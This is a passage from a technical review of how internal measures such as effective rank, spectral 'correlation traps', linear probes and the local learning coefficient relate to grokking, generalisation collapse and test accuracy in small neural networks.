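By the time the model generalised, the effective rank had completed 0.87 of its total fall in the transformer without LayerNorm, 0.66 in the MLP and 0.25 in the transformer with LayerNorm. If the rank fell from 50 to 10 over a run, a share of 0.87 would put it at about 15 at generalisation, and a share of 0.25 would put it at 40. In the actual runs, the rank at generalisation was about 1.5 times its final value in the transformer without LayerNorm and 3.2 times its final value in the transformer with LayerNorm.

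This comparison changes only one component, so it is fairly good evidence that LayerNorm delays compression in this setting. The exact figures are less certain because the experiment used few seeds and stopped after 60,000 steps.

Truong also tested whether LayerNorm delays compression by making later computations insensitive to the overall size of their inputs, which might let a network answer correctly before its embedding has compressed. If so, a simpler rescaling of the embedding's output should also delay compression. Truong predicted in advance that the share of compression completed would fall below 0.40, but it was 0.90. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, applies learned scaling factors and acts at several points in the network, and any of these could cause the delay.

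### Whether rank and loss fall together

Truong presents the delay as a correction to a claim by Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and tracked the singular values of all its weight matrices. They write that the drop in validation loss "coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior". Yunis (2026) repeats the claim in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* and reports a similar pattern in a 12-layer MLP that classifies handwritten digits.

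The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Yunis and colleagues report when the rank starts to fall, while Truong reports when it stops, and a fall that starts at generalisation can easily take another 10,000 steps to finish. The transformer used by Yunis and colleagues also closely follows the design of Nanda and colleagues, which has no LayerNorm. In Truong's transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the compression was complete at generalisation.

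But part of that 87% is probably unrelated to generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra point out that weight decay erases a network's random starting weights early in training. In their transformers, this alone lowered the effective rank of one weight matrix to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network ever generalised, so they measured compression only after step 4,000. The later fall began about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, when accuracy was around 34% and rising, and 63% of the fall came after accuracy reached 95%.

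Yunis also suggests that weight decay may push a network towards generalisation by lowering its rank. If so, limiting the rank from the start should make the network generalise sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this on a matrix whose final solution needs about 13 directions. They limited the matrix's rank by writing it as a product of two others, and compared these runs with a control that had the same product form but no limit.

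| Limit on directions | Runs that generalised | Average step of generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |

Limiting the embedding was worse, and 15 of 20 runs did not generalise within the 25,000 steps allowed. A fixed limit is cruder than gradual compression, and there were only five runs per condition, but the results do not support the idea that low rank makes generalisation happen earlier.

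### Why other measures give different dates

A network that places numbers on a circle should arrange its embeddings in a loop. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for such loops with persistent homology. This method connects points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. One long-lasting loop emerged as the networks generalised. When the researchers shuffled 20% or more of the training labels, the transformers did not generalise and the link between topology and test accuracy largely disappeared.

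In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the topological measures did. Tang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so this delay spans only two checkpoints. In the MLPs there was almost no delay.

Sivasankar shows that the order of events can depend on how a researcher arranges the data. The measure of agreement between hidden units relies on wave patterns across the answers, so it depends on their order. For multiplication modulo a prime, the natural order follows the powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If we count positions from zero, multiplying two numbers adds their positions (wrapping round after position 5), so 3 × 2 = 6 corresponds to 1 + 2 = 3.

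Sivasankar applied the measure to the same activations in power order and in ordinary numerical order. In power order, it reached its threshold before generalisation on average, whereas in numerical order it reached the same threshold only afterwards, if at all. Untrained networks already score higher in power order, which explains part of the gap, but even after a correction for this, the measure reached its threshold earlier in power order in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime. An earlier version of the paper presented this type of measure as a causal precursor of grokking, and Truong cites it as a contrast to effective rank. Sivasankar has since withdrawn the causal and predictive claims.

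The published dates therefore refer to different events as well as different measures:

| Measure | Event | Timing relative to generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of activations, MLPs (Kazanskii) | Halves | Over 200,000 steps before |
| Agreement between units, power order (Sivasankar) | Reaches threshold | About 400 to 2,000 steps before |
| Agreement between units, numerical order (Sivasankar) | Reaches threshold | About 1,300 to 2,300 steps after |
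| Rank of one transformer weight matrix (Mehendale and Chopra) | Falls fastest | About 900 steps after |
| Embedding topology, transformers (Tang and colleagues) | Changes with accuracy | About 1,000 steps after |
| Embedding rank, MLPs (Truong) | Settles | About 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |

The step counts are not directly comparable, because the networks differ in size, task and learning rate. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that several measures of internal representations change continuously through training, without a jump at generalisation. A researcher also has to choose a threshold to say when such a measure changed, and that choice can determine whether it appears to change before or after generalisation.

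### What the final value describes

Effective rank may not describe the learned solution even after it settles. Mehendale and Chopra took three MLPs that had reached 100% test accuracy by step 20,000 and trained them for another 80,000 steps with different values of ε. This small constant in the AdamW training algorithm prevents division by zero, but it also controls the size of the updates once gradients become very small. The first layer's effective rank started at 115.1 and ended at 117.8 with ε = 10⁻⁶, 104.8 with 10⁻⁸ and 94.7 with 10⁻⁹. A researcher who used the final value to measure the circuit's complexity would also have been measuring the effect of ε.

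Mehendale and Chopra also counted how many directions of each weight matrix a network needs to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. In the transformers, this count was 27 to 53 at 3,000 steps before generalisation, 11 to 17 at generalisation and 9 to 14 at 3,000 steps after it, so the count had nearly stopped falling by the time the network generalised. In the MLPs, the count stayed above 120 out of 128 while effective rank fell, so the late fall in rank did not mean that those networks were using fewer directions.

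## When internal measures and test accuracy disagree

Researchers usually judge an internal measure by whether it moves with test accuracy, but when the two disagree, either can be misleading. The internal measure may be at fault when, as Truong and colleagues saw, entropy collapses in an MLP that never generalises. Test accuracy may be at fault when a network holds information that its last layer doesn't use. Three studies from 2026 report different kinds of disagreement, and whether the internal measure or test accuracy is the better criterion depends on the property being assessed.

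### A network that generalised and then got worse

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network for ten million steps, far longer than is usual in work on grokking. The network was an MLP with three layers of weights and 200 units in each hidden layer, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits from only 1,000 MNIST training images. Prakash and Martin multiplied the usual starting weights by eight and switched off weight decay.

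Training accuracy reached 100% within 100,000 steps and stayed there. Test accuracy rose more slowly, peaked at around one million steps, and then fell to about 50%. Prakash and Martin call this late fall anti-grokking. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so the fall is not the return to chance that their abstract describes, but it is far too large to be noise on a test set of 10,000 images. The average test accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 also dropped, from 97% to 68%.

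A network's accuracy looks much the same before it generalises and after it collapses, with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Prakash and Martin looked for a difference in the weights, using two measures that need no data.

### The heavy-tail exponent

The first measure describes the large eigenvalues of a layer. For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, one computes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values divided by N. In trained networks their histogram often has a long tail of large values, to which one can fit a power law:

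density of eigenvalues at size λ ∝ λ^(−α), for λ above a chosen starting point

The heavy-tail exponent α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. With α = 3, eigenvalues above a given size become a hundred times rarer when that size increases tenfold. With α = 2 they become ten times rarer, and with α = 1.5 only about three times. A low exponent therefore means that a few directions dominate the layer.

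In the theory Prakash and Martin use, a layer with α above 5 or 6 is close to random, one with α near 2 is ideally trained, and one with α below 2 has overfitted. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) suggests why 2 is special. An unbounded power law with α of 2 or less has no finite average, because a few extreme values dominate any sample. Martin hypothesizes that a layer in this state reflects the peculiarities of its training data. He presents the importance of α ≈ 2 as an empirical claim that this argument supports but does not prove.

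The exponent is also hard to measure precisely. Prakash and Martin warn that the fit is very sensitive to the tail's starting point, which their software chooses automatically. Even with a known starting point, 25 independent values from a power law with α = 2 would give a standard error of about 0.2, so a layer with an estimated exponent of 1.9 may not differ from one at 2.1.

### Finding correlation traps by shuffling

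The second measure counts what Prakash and Martin call correlation traps:

1. Shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix at random, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps the same values.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix as before.
3. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of eigenvalues to expect from a large matrix of independent random entries.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie clearly above this range. Each one is a trap.

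If the entries have variance σ² and N is at least as large as M, the range ends at

upper edge = σ² (1 + √(M/N))²

For a 200 × 200 matrix whose entries have variance 1, the upper edge is 4. If one entry grows to 40, the largest eigenvalue is at least 40²/200 = 8 wherever the shuffle puts that entry. This is above the edge, so the entry creates a trap.

The name is a little misleading, because shuffling removes the correlations between weights. A trap that survives shuffling must come from the values themselves, for example from a few very large weights or an average far from zero. In the MNIST network, for example, the first layer contained a weight of about −14.8 after the collapse, although most of the layer's weights were still near zero.

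### How well the two signals did

| Network and measure | Before generalising | At peak test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average exponent | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Modular addition, average exponent | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition, traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The exponent worked on MNIST but not on modular addition, where it rose after the collapse almost to its value before generalisation and so could not distinguish the two states. It also gave false alarms, because four of the transformer's eight weight matrices had exponents below 2 when test accuracy was at its peak.

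Prakash and Martin respond that the transformer was strongly overfitted in every phase. That is a strange way to describe a network that answers 97% of unseen sums correctly, and describing it that way makes their theory very hard to refute. A more natural explanation is that a circuit built from a few frequencies needs only a few dominant directions. They also found many layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss language models, but for the same reason, this is weak evidence that those models have overfitted.

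The exponent did not give an early warning either. Prakash and Martin (2025) treated the exponent as their main signal in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, the first version of this work, and wrote that it fell below 2 before test accuracy dropped. In the 2026 paper, they place the fall just after the drop and make traps the main signal, though they still describe the exponent as an early warning.

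Traps did better because, on both tasks, they were absent before generalisation and present after the collapse. They therefore distinguish two states that accuracy alone does not. It is less clear whether they appear early enough to warn of a collapse, because the 2025 paper lists one trap in each MNIST layer at peak accuracy, while the 2026 paper lists none.

Traps also appeared in a control run with slight weight decay, whose test accuracy slipped a little and then stayed near its peak. By the end, this network had two traps in its first layer and one in its second. The collapsed network also had one in its second layer. An alarm set to go off at the first trap would therefore have flagged a network that was still working well.

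In a later paper, *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated the MNIST experiment in ten runs, shuffled each layer 50 times and trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a third task. Traps again appeared as test accuracy declined. Prakash and Martin also compared traps with kurtosis, a standard statistic that rises when a few values are extreme. Traps tracked the decline in both the GPT-2-style model and the modular addition network, while kurtosis tracked it only in the GPT-2-style model. This is some evidence that traps have incremental validity over kurtosis, though it comes from very few tasks.

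The later paper also reports that suppressing the traps improved generalisation more than changing an equal number of the largest weights by an equal total amount, which supports the view that some traps cause harm. But Prakash and Martin also found traps that had no effect on behaviour and others that supported useful predictions. They can estimate how much a trap influences the outputs by feeding in random inputs, but they need labelled test data to tell whether that influence is good or bad.

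### Measures that missed the collapse

Prakash and Martin compared their signals with the overall size of the weights and with three measures from Golechha's *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (2024). Golechha had trained a very similar MNIST network but stopped at 100,000 steps, long before any collapse would have been visible.

**Activation sparsity**, the share of a layer's activations that fall below a small threshold, rose during most of training and kept rising through the collapse. It dipped slightly near peak accuracy, but it also did so in the run with weight decay, which did not collapse.

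**Absolute weight entropy** is the sum of −|w| log |w| over all the weights in a layer. Golechha took a sharp fall in it as a sign of generalisation, but it also fell sharply during the collapse, so anyone relying on it would have thought the network was improving. The formula helps to explain this fall, because it depends on the size of the weights as well as their spread. Unlike spectral entropy, it does not first divide the values by their total. A hundred weights of 0.5 give an entropy of 34.7, while a hundred weights of 2 give −138.6, although both sets are perfectly even.

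**Approximate local circuit complexity** measures how much the network's output probabilities change when a random 10% of the weights are set to zero. Golechha linked low values to stable, general solutions. The measure stayed low during the collapse, apart from some noise at the end. Prakash and Martin computed it on training examples, which the network still classified perfectly, so it may have missed a change that would have been obvious on new images.

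Weight norm is harder to interpret because it can grow while a network generalises. Golechha produced this result by adding a small reward for large weights to the training objective, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay. In the main MNIST experiment, the norm grew through both the rise in test accuracy and the collapse.

But Prakash and Martin also ran a version with the starting weights multiplied by four instead of eight. The weight norm averaged 17.5 before generalisation, 16.8 while test accuracy was high and 27.6 after the collapse. In that network, a single threshold on weight norm would have separated the collapse from both earlier phases.

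### Which criterion to trust after a collapse

Test accuracy is the better criterion for whether a network can recognise new digits, because it measures this directly. The measures that did not detect the collapse failed as measures of generalisation, though they may track something else.

Traps could be useful to someone who has downloaded a model's weights but has no suitable test data. A team training its own model can usually watch test accuracy, so it would benefit from traps only if they appeared before accuracy fell. To test this, researchers could choose a trap count in advance as the alarm threshold and apply it to new runs, including long runs that never collapse. They should compare its lead time and false alarms with those of two simpler alarms, one based on falling test accuracy and the other on the largest weight. Mehendale and Chopra found that ε, a small constant in AdamW,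 affects weight spectra late in training, so researchers could also vary ε to see whether the collapse is partly a product of the training algorithm.

Prakash and Martin used a test from earlier work to examine what went wrong inside the transformer on modular addition. They identified three frequencies that it used to add, which held about 28% of the embedding's energy before generalisation, 89% at peak accuracy and 12% after the collapse. The final drop matches the fall in test accuracy, and they suggest that the network had forgotten what it learned.

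Their output measurements make this less certain. After the collapse, the strongest of the three frequencies had about 48 times as much power in the logits as at peak accuracy. When Prakash and Martin averaged the logits over all pairs of numbers, the correct answer still had the highest score. Averaging cancels errors that are specific to individual pairs, so the adding circuit may have survived while such errors overrode its output. Restricted loss would help to test this. If the logits still gave correct answers to unseen sums when reduced to the three frequencies, the network would not have forgotten the rule.

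### What a network encodes and what its last layer uses

A network can also give wrong answers because its last layer makes poor use of good information. *Two Speeds of Learning* separates these possibilities by writing the network as

output = W φ(x)

The encoder φ is every layer except the last, and φ(x) is the list of activations it produces for an input x. The readout W is the final layer, which turns those activations into scores for the possible answers.

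To judge the encoder separately, the researchers freeze it and train a new readout, called a linear probe, on the same training examples, with strong weight decay to discourage memorisation. If the probe does much better on unseen examples than the network does, the encoder holds information that the network's own readout uses badly. For example, in a network trained with some deliberately wrong labels, the probe was more accurate than the network when both were scored against the correct labels.

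The second main measure, the critical dimension, measures how robustly the encoder separates different answers. The researchers project the activations onto a random set of directions and check whether a flat boundary can still separate activations for different answers. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions needed for this to succeed half the time, so lower is better. On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, it fell gradually during training. Between 5% and 50% of its total fall on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise, so test accuracy understated how much the encoder had improved.

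The researchers found the opposite in Liu and colleagues' well-known 2022 example of grokking on MNIST. While test accuracy was low, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the encoder worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests an overfitted readout. Liu and colleagues had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. With ordinary starting weights and more data, both the delay in generalization and the warning signs disappeared.

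*Two Speeds of Learning* therefore treats this example as an artefact of the training recipe. An unusual recipe alone does not prove this, since grokking on modular addition also depends on limited data. The encoder evidence is more persuasive because it shows that the long delay on MNIST did not hide the steady improvement seen in the other tasks. The researchers add that the network reached only about 80% test accuracy by the end, whereas a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98%. That comparison is weaker evidence because 98% is typical of training on all the images.

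Given these results, the late rise in test accuracy in Prakash and Martin's MNIST experiment may partly have been a recovery from a bad start, since that experiment used the same number of images and also started from greatly enlarged weights. This does not explain the collapse, which came much later and also happened in a transformer trained on modular addition. It is unclear, however, whether an MNIST network trained in the normal way would collapse at all. A long run with ordinary starting weights and the full training set could test this.

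The probe could also show whether the damage is in the encoder or the readout. Researchers could freeze the collapsed MNIST encoder and train a new last layer on the same 1,000 images. If test accuracy recovered, the readout would be at fault, and if it did not, the encoder would have lost information. Counting traps does not distinguish these cases because traps appeared in both layers. In the version with starting weights multiplied by four, the first layer averaged 7 traps after the collapse and the output layer averaged 5.5.

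Test accuracy measures what the network does now, while the probe measures what it could do with a retrained last layer, so the better criterion here depends on the purpose. A safety team worried that light retraining might bring out an ability would have good reason to look at the probe, even while test accuracy was low.

### An internal signal at chance accuracy

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studies a 30-million-parameter network that applies the same four-layer block repeatedly before it answers. The network answers questions about an invented world of entities and relations. A two-hop question, such as "Who is the brother of Ana's teacher?", names an entity and two relations to follow. There are 40 possible answers, so uniform guessing gives an accuracy of 0.025.

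At one point in training, accuracy on new two-hop questions was 0.025, but an internal measure of the network's response to the content of questions was 93.25. The control for grammatical structure gave 88.5, and Lam-Muir had required in advance that the signal exceed 89.5. If the measure is taken at face value, the network was responding to what the questions meant before it could answer them.

This is weak evidence for a hidden ability. The paper does not explain the measure's scale, so it is hard to judge whether a margin of 3.75 is large. Lam-Muir reports the margin for a single moment and calls it a local, descriptive observation. A signal checked at many moments also has many chances to cross a threshold. Lam-Muir had this problem elsewhere in the study, when a classification rule fixed in advance labelled an essentially flat accuracy curve as a gradual climb. The rule relied on the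 curve's highest point, so a single result of 3 correct out of 40, among 1,643 measurements, caused this error.

Linear probes gave a more interpretable result. Lam-Muir used two networks, one trained on questions in English-like sentences and the other on questions in abstract symbols. For each network, Lam-Muir trained probes to read the answer from the activations, using only questions that the network had not yet answered correctly.

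| Accuracy at reading the future answer | English-like | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on trained network | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on untrained network | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Frequency baseline | 4.8% | 4.6% |

The symbolic result is fairly convincing, since the probe was more than twice as accurate as either control. The English-like result is much weaker, because a baseline that uses only the frequency of each answer comes within a percentage point of the probe's accuracy. Lam-Muir gives a p-value of 0.013, but this compares the probe with shuffled data, where accuracy averaged 2.9%, rather than with the frequency baseline.

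Behaviour was also a poor guide to what would come next. The network trained on English-like sentences needed 13,055 epochs to master three-hop questions. In that time it never got more than 3 of 40 four-hop questions right, but once four-hop training began, it mastered them in eight epochs. Lam-Muir rightly leaves open whether the network already had most of what it needed or learned quickly from the new examples.

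### Why the full curve could not be measured

Lam-Muir concluded that running the probe at every checkpoint could not produce a meaningful curve of when answers became readable, because the probe uses only questions that the network cannot yet answer, and that set of questions changes as the network learns.

Suppose there are 100 unanswered questions. The probe reads the answers to 30 easy ones with 20% accuracy and to 70 hard ones with 5% accuracy, for an average of 9.5%. Once the network learns to answer the easy questions, they leave the group and the average drops to 5%, even though the probe is as accurate on the hard questions as before.

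Lam-Muir looked for a fixed group of questions that stayed eligible over several checkpoints, with at least two questions for each of the 40 answers. No such group existed, even for two neighbouring checkpoints. Only 54.6% of eligible questions were still eligible at the next checkpoint, and 8.9% left because the network had learned to answer them. If both figures refer to the same group, those questions were about a fifth of all departures. The problem Lam-Muir emphasises is real, but most of the turnover must have had other causes.

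The conclusion applies to this design, but not to every study that tracks how readable a network's answers become. Researchers could choose a set of questions in advance and probe all of them at every checkpoint, including those the network already answers. This would keep the population fixed, but the curve would no longer describe only answers the network cannot yet give.

Held-out accuracy is clearly the better test of whether the network can answer two-hop questions, and at 0.025 the claim that it can fails. The probe is better for testing whether the network's activations contain information about the answer, provided that it beats both the untrained network and the frequency baseline. Neither measure shows whether the network uses that information.

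Lam-Muir proposes testing this by transplanting internal states. Researchers would take the state that seems to represent Ana's teacher and insert it while the network is identifying the brother of Ben's teacher. If the network uses that state, its answer should move towards the brother of Ana's teacher. At a checkpoint where accuracy is still at chance, they would have to look for a rise in that answer's probability, because the network might not yet be able to complete the second hop.

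## The local learning coefficient: a measure with known right answers

When an internal measure and test accuracy disagree, it would help to know the internal measure's correct value. The local learning coefficient measures a trained network's effective complexity, and researchers sometimes know its correct value because mathematicians have worked out exact values for one family of networks. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights produce the same outputs. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined it for individual trained networks and proposed a way to estimate it.

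### How fast the volume of good weights shrinks

Suppose a network's weights w* are at a local minimum of the loss, so that no small change to them lowers it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m is 1 in the simplest cases, which removes the logarithm.

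In a network with only two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the weights within the tolerance fill a circle of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the area 10,000-fold in the first case but only about tenfold in the second. The second network's weights therefore need much less precise values, even though there are just as many of them.

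If the loss rises as the square of the distance in all d directions, each direction contributes 1/2 and λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The coefficient resembles a parameter count that ignores unused parameters. For a network with 1.9 million weights that classified handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues estimated it at about 1,000, whereas d/2 would be over 900,000.

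Steepness does not affect the coefficient. A loss of 100w₁² + w₂² also gives λ = 1, because the steeper direction makes the area smaller at every tolerance without changing how it scales with the tolerance.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random and record how much the loss L rises on average:

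estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of disturbed weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, is normally 1/log n. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700, so an average rise of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 434. The disturbed weights w come from a distribution with density proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps them near w*. In a bowl-shaped landscape, steep directions hold the weights closer to the minimum, so each direction adds about 1/2 to the estimate however steep it is.

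To draw these weights, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step moves the weights down the gradient, pulls them back towards w* and shifts them at random. Three settings matter most:

- **Step size.** If it is too small, the weights have not spread out by the time sampling ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the calculation becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or infinite.
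- **Localisation, γ.** If the pull is too weak, the sampler can escape to a different minimum. If it is too strong, it overwhelms the loss, and the estimate no longer reflects the landscape.
- **Temperature.** A higher temperature (a smaller β) lets the sampler explore weights with a higher loss.

The true coefficient can't be negative, but an estimate can be if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*. This is a particular risk during training, because the network has not yet reached a minimum and the definition does not strictly apply. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, obtained stable estimates throughout training by using strong localisation, with γ of at least 100 for language models. Lau and colleagues suggest a γ of 1 to 10 when a sampler isn't working properly.

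A negative estimate is at least obviously wrong. If the same problem lowered an estimate from 400 to 300, the error might go unnoticed. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand in their experiments on image classifiers. These cases were rare, but a team using the coefficient as an alarm would need to decide in advance how to handle them.

Different settings also make values hard to compare across studies. Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the sampler's batch size, which was 100 for their language models, so their nβ was only about 22. They found that settings which worked at the end of training could fail at earlier checkpoints. To smooth the curve, they reused the same random noise at every checkpoint. This makes changes easier to see, but it also means that a smooth curve is not evidence of precise estimates.

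### Checks against exact values

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no other operations between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many sets of matrices give the same product, so the network's loss landscape has the kind of degeneracy that the coefficient measures. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the exact coefficient of these networks.

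Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula on about 550 random networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights each. After they tuned the sampler for each size class, the estimates were close to the exact values across the range. However, the formula gives the smallest coefficient among all optimal solutions, while they measured the coefficient at a randomly chosen one, where the true value could have been higher.

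Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. Some were "special" points, the most degenerate solutions, and others were "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate. Each of the five samplers they tested could give the right answer on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, based on the RMSProp and Adam training algorithms, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

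Researchers studying training often need only the order of the coefficients, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how many pairs of networks each sampler ranked correctly. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes.

The pattern of bias is more worrying for anyone tracking a training run. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special ones. Because this bias depends on the geometry being measured, it can distort comparisons between checkpoints, which a constant bias would not. If training moved a network from a generic point to a special one, SGLD would exaggerate the fall in complexity. The adaptive samplers instead gave estimates that were too high at generic points.

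Outside deep linear networks, researchers usually can't check an estimate against the right answer, so it matters whether they can recognize a bad estimate without one. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this on single attention heads in a four-layer language model. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version of SGLD failed obviously, returning no number, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which relates the coefficient to how far language models can be compressed, uses an adaptive sampler like the RMSProp version.

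A sampler that works on deep linear networks may still fail on transformers. In deep linear networks the coefficient is always half the number of constrained directions, but in other networks it can be lower. No theorem explains why the samplers work even on deep linear networks, because the existing proofs require limits on the loss that these networks violate when they have more than one layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks, which could reveal an estimate that is too high but not one that is too low.

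### Dividing transformer training into stages

Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to look for stages in the training of two small transformers. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. They plotted the estimated coefficient against the logarithm of training time, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it became flat. Then they looked for changes in each network's behaviour and structure. The language model had five stages:

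| Training steps | Changes found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | Uses word position and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads start to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.

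This evidence doesn't depend on the coefficient, and some of it matches the stage boundaries well. The model's predictions were closest to simple word-pair frequencies around step 900, at the first boundary. Deleting the model's information about word position began to worsen its predictions only in the second stage. Similar stages appeared in runs with other seeds.

Other changes continued across stage boundaries. Attention to the previous token kept rising through the third and fourth stages, and the heads that later formed the induction circuit began working together in the second. In the regression model, performance on unusually large inputs worsened and weights in the last normalisation layer collapsed during both the third and fourth stages. The main difference was that the collapse spread to earlier layers in the fourth stage, which is fairly weak evidence for a boundary between the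 two.

Hoogland and colleagues also knew where the boundaries were when they looked for changes. A transformer learns so much early in training that almost any division of that period might seem meaningful. A stricter test would place boundaries at random many times and count how often they matched the observed changes as well as the original boundaries did.

This method is better suited to studying a finished run than to giving warnings during training. A plateau can be recognised only after it ends, and neither a rise nor a fall in the coefficient reliably means that an ability is forming. The coefficient fell in the language model's third stage, while parts of the induction circuit were developing, and Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories do not explain such falls. Computing time is another obstacle. Estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint of this tiny language model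 took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, although using fewer samples reduced later runs to about two hours on Google's TPU chips.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) later estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads to follow how the heads took on different roles. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning.

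### The weight norm as a rival

Stan van Wingerden estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small network that grokked (*Stan van Wingerden's Shortform*, LessWrong). The estimate closely followed test loss, even though it used only training data.

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect this. In Bayesian learning from n examples, the error on new data is approximately λ/n, so a less complex solution should generalise better. But van Wingerden points out that ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, and that taking more training steps is not the same as seeing more examples.

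A reply to the post asked whether either of two simpler measures would predict test loss equally well. One was the weight norm, and the other was the average log-probability that the network gives to all possible answers, not just the correct one. If a network's guesses on unseen sums were unrelated to the right answers, its test loss would be the negative of this average. This assumption is reasonable for a network that has only memorised, but it should fail once the network generalises.

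A later reply concluded that the coefficient and the weight norm measured basically the same thing in this experiment, though not in every setting. The comparison was informal and covered few runs, but it is a reason to require evidence that the coefficient is more informative than the norm, because calculating the norm takes almost no time while each estimate of the coefficient requires many sampling steps. The norm is also a strong alternative in grokking experiments, where Truong and colleagues found that freezing it prevented generalisation.

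Researchers could settle the matter by training many networks that grok at different times and testing whether the coefficient still predicts test loss among runs with the same norm. They could also vary the norm without changing the network's function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. This changes the norm but not the true coefficient. Lau and colleagues confirmed that their estimates stayed constant under such rescaling, but only after they adjusted the sampler by hand to compensate.

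There is better evidence that the local learning coefficient adds information beyond curvature. In the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that statistics of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature, did not show the stage boundaries clearly.

### A test on a billion-parameter model

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, an earlier post that van Wingerden's experiment builds on, proposes that similar sampling could distinguish how industry-scale networks generalise. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests the method under demanding conditions on a larger model. It covers all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings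 of nested brackets, which the final model got right 59.5% of the time.

They first identified a circuit without using the coefficient. It contained 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers). When they deleted the directions that record which brackets are open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 60%. This gave them an independent criterion for judging the geometric measures.

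The standard sampler did not stay near the trained model. It moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When localisation was strong enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the localisation term. Ji and colleagues therefore accepted only small disturbances that left the predictions almost unchanged.

Within this region the loss was almost perfectly bowl-shaped, so the estimate followed from curvature alone:

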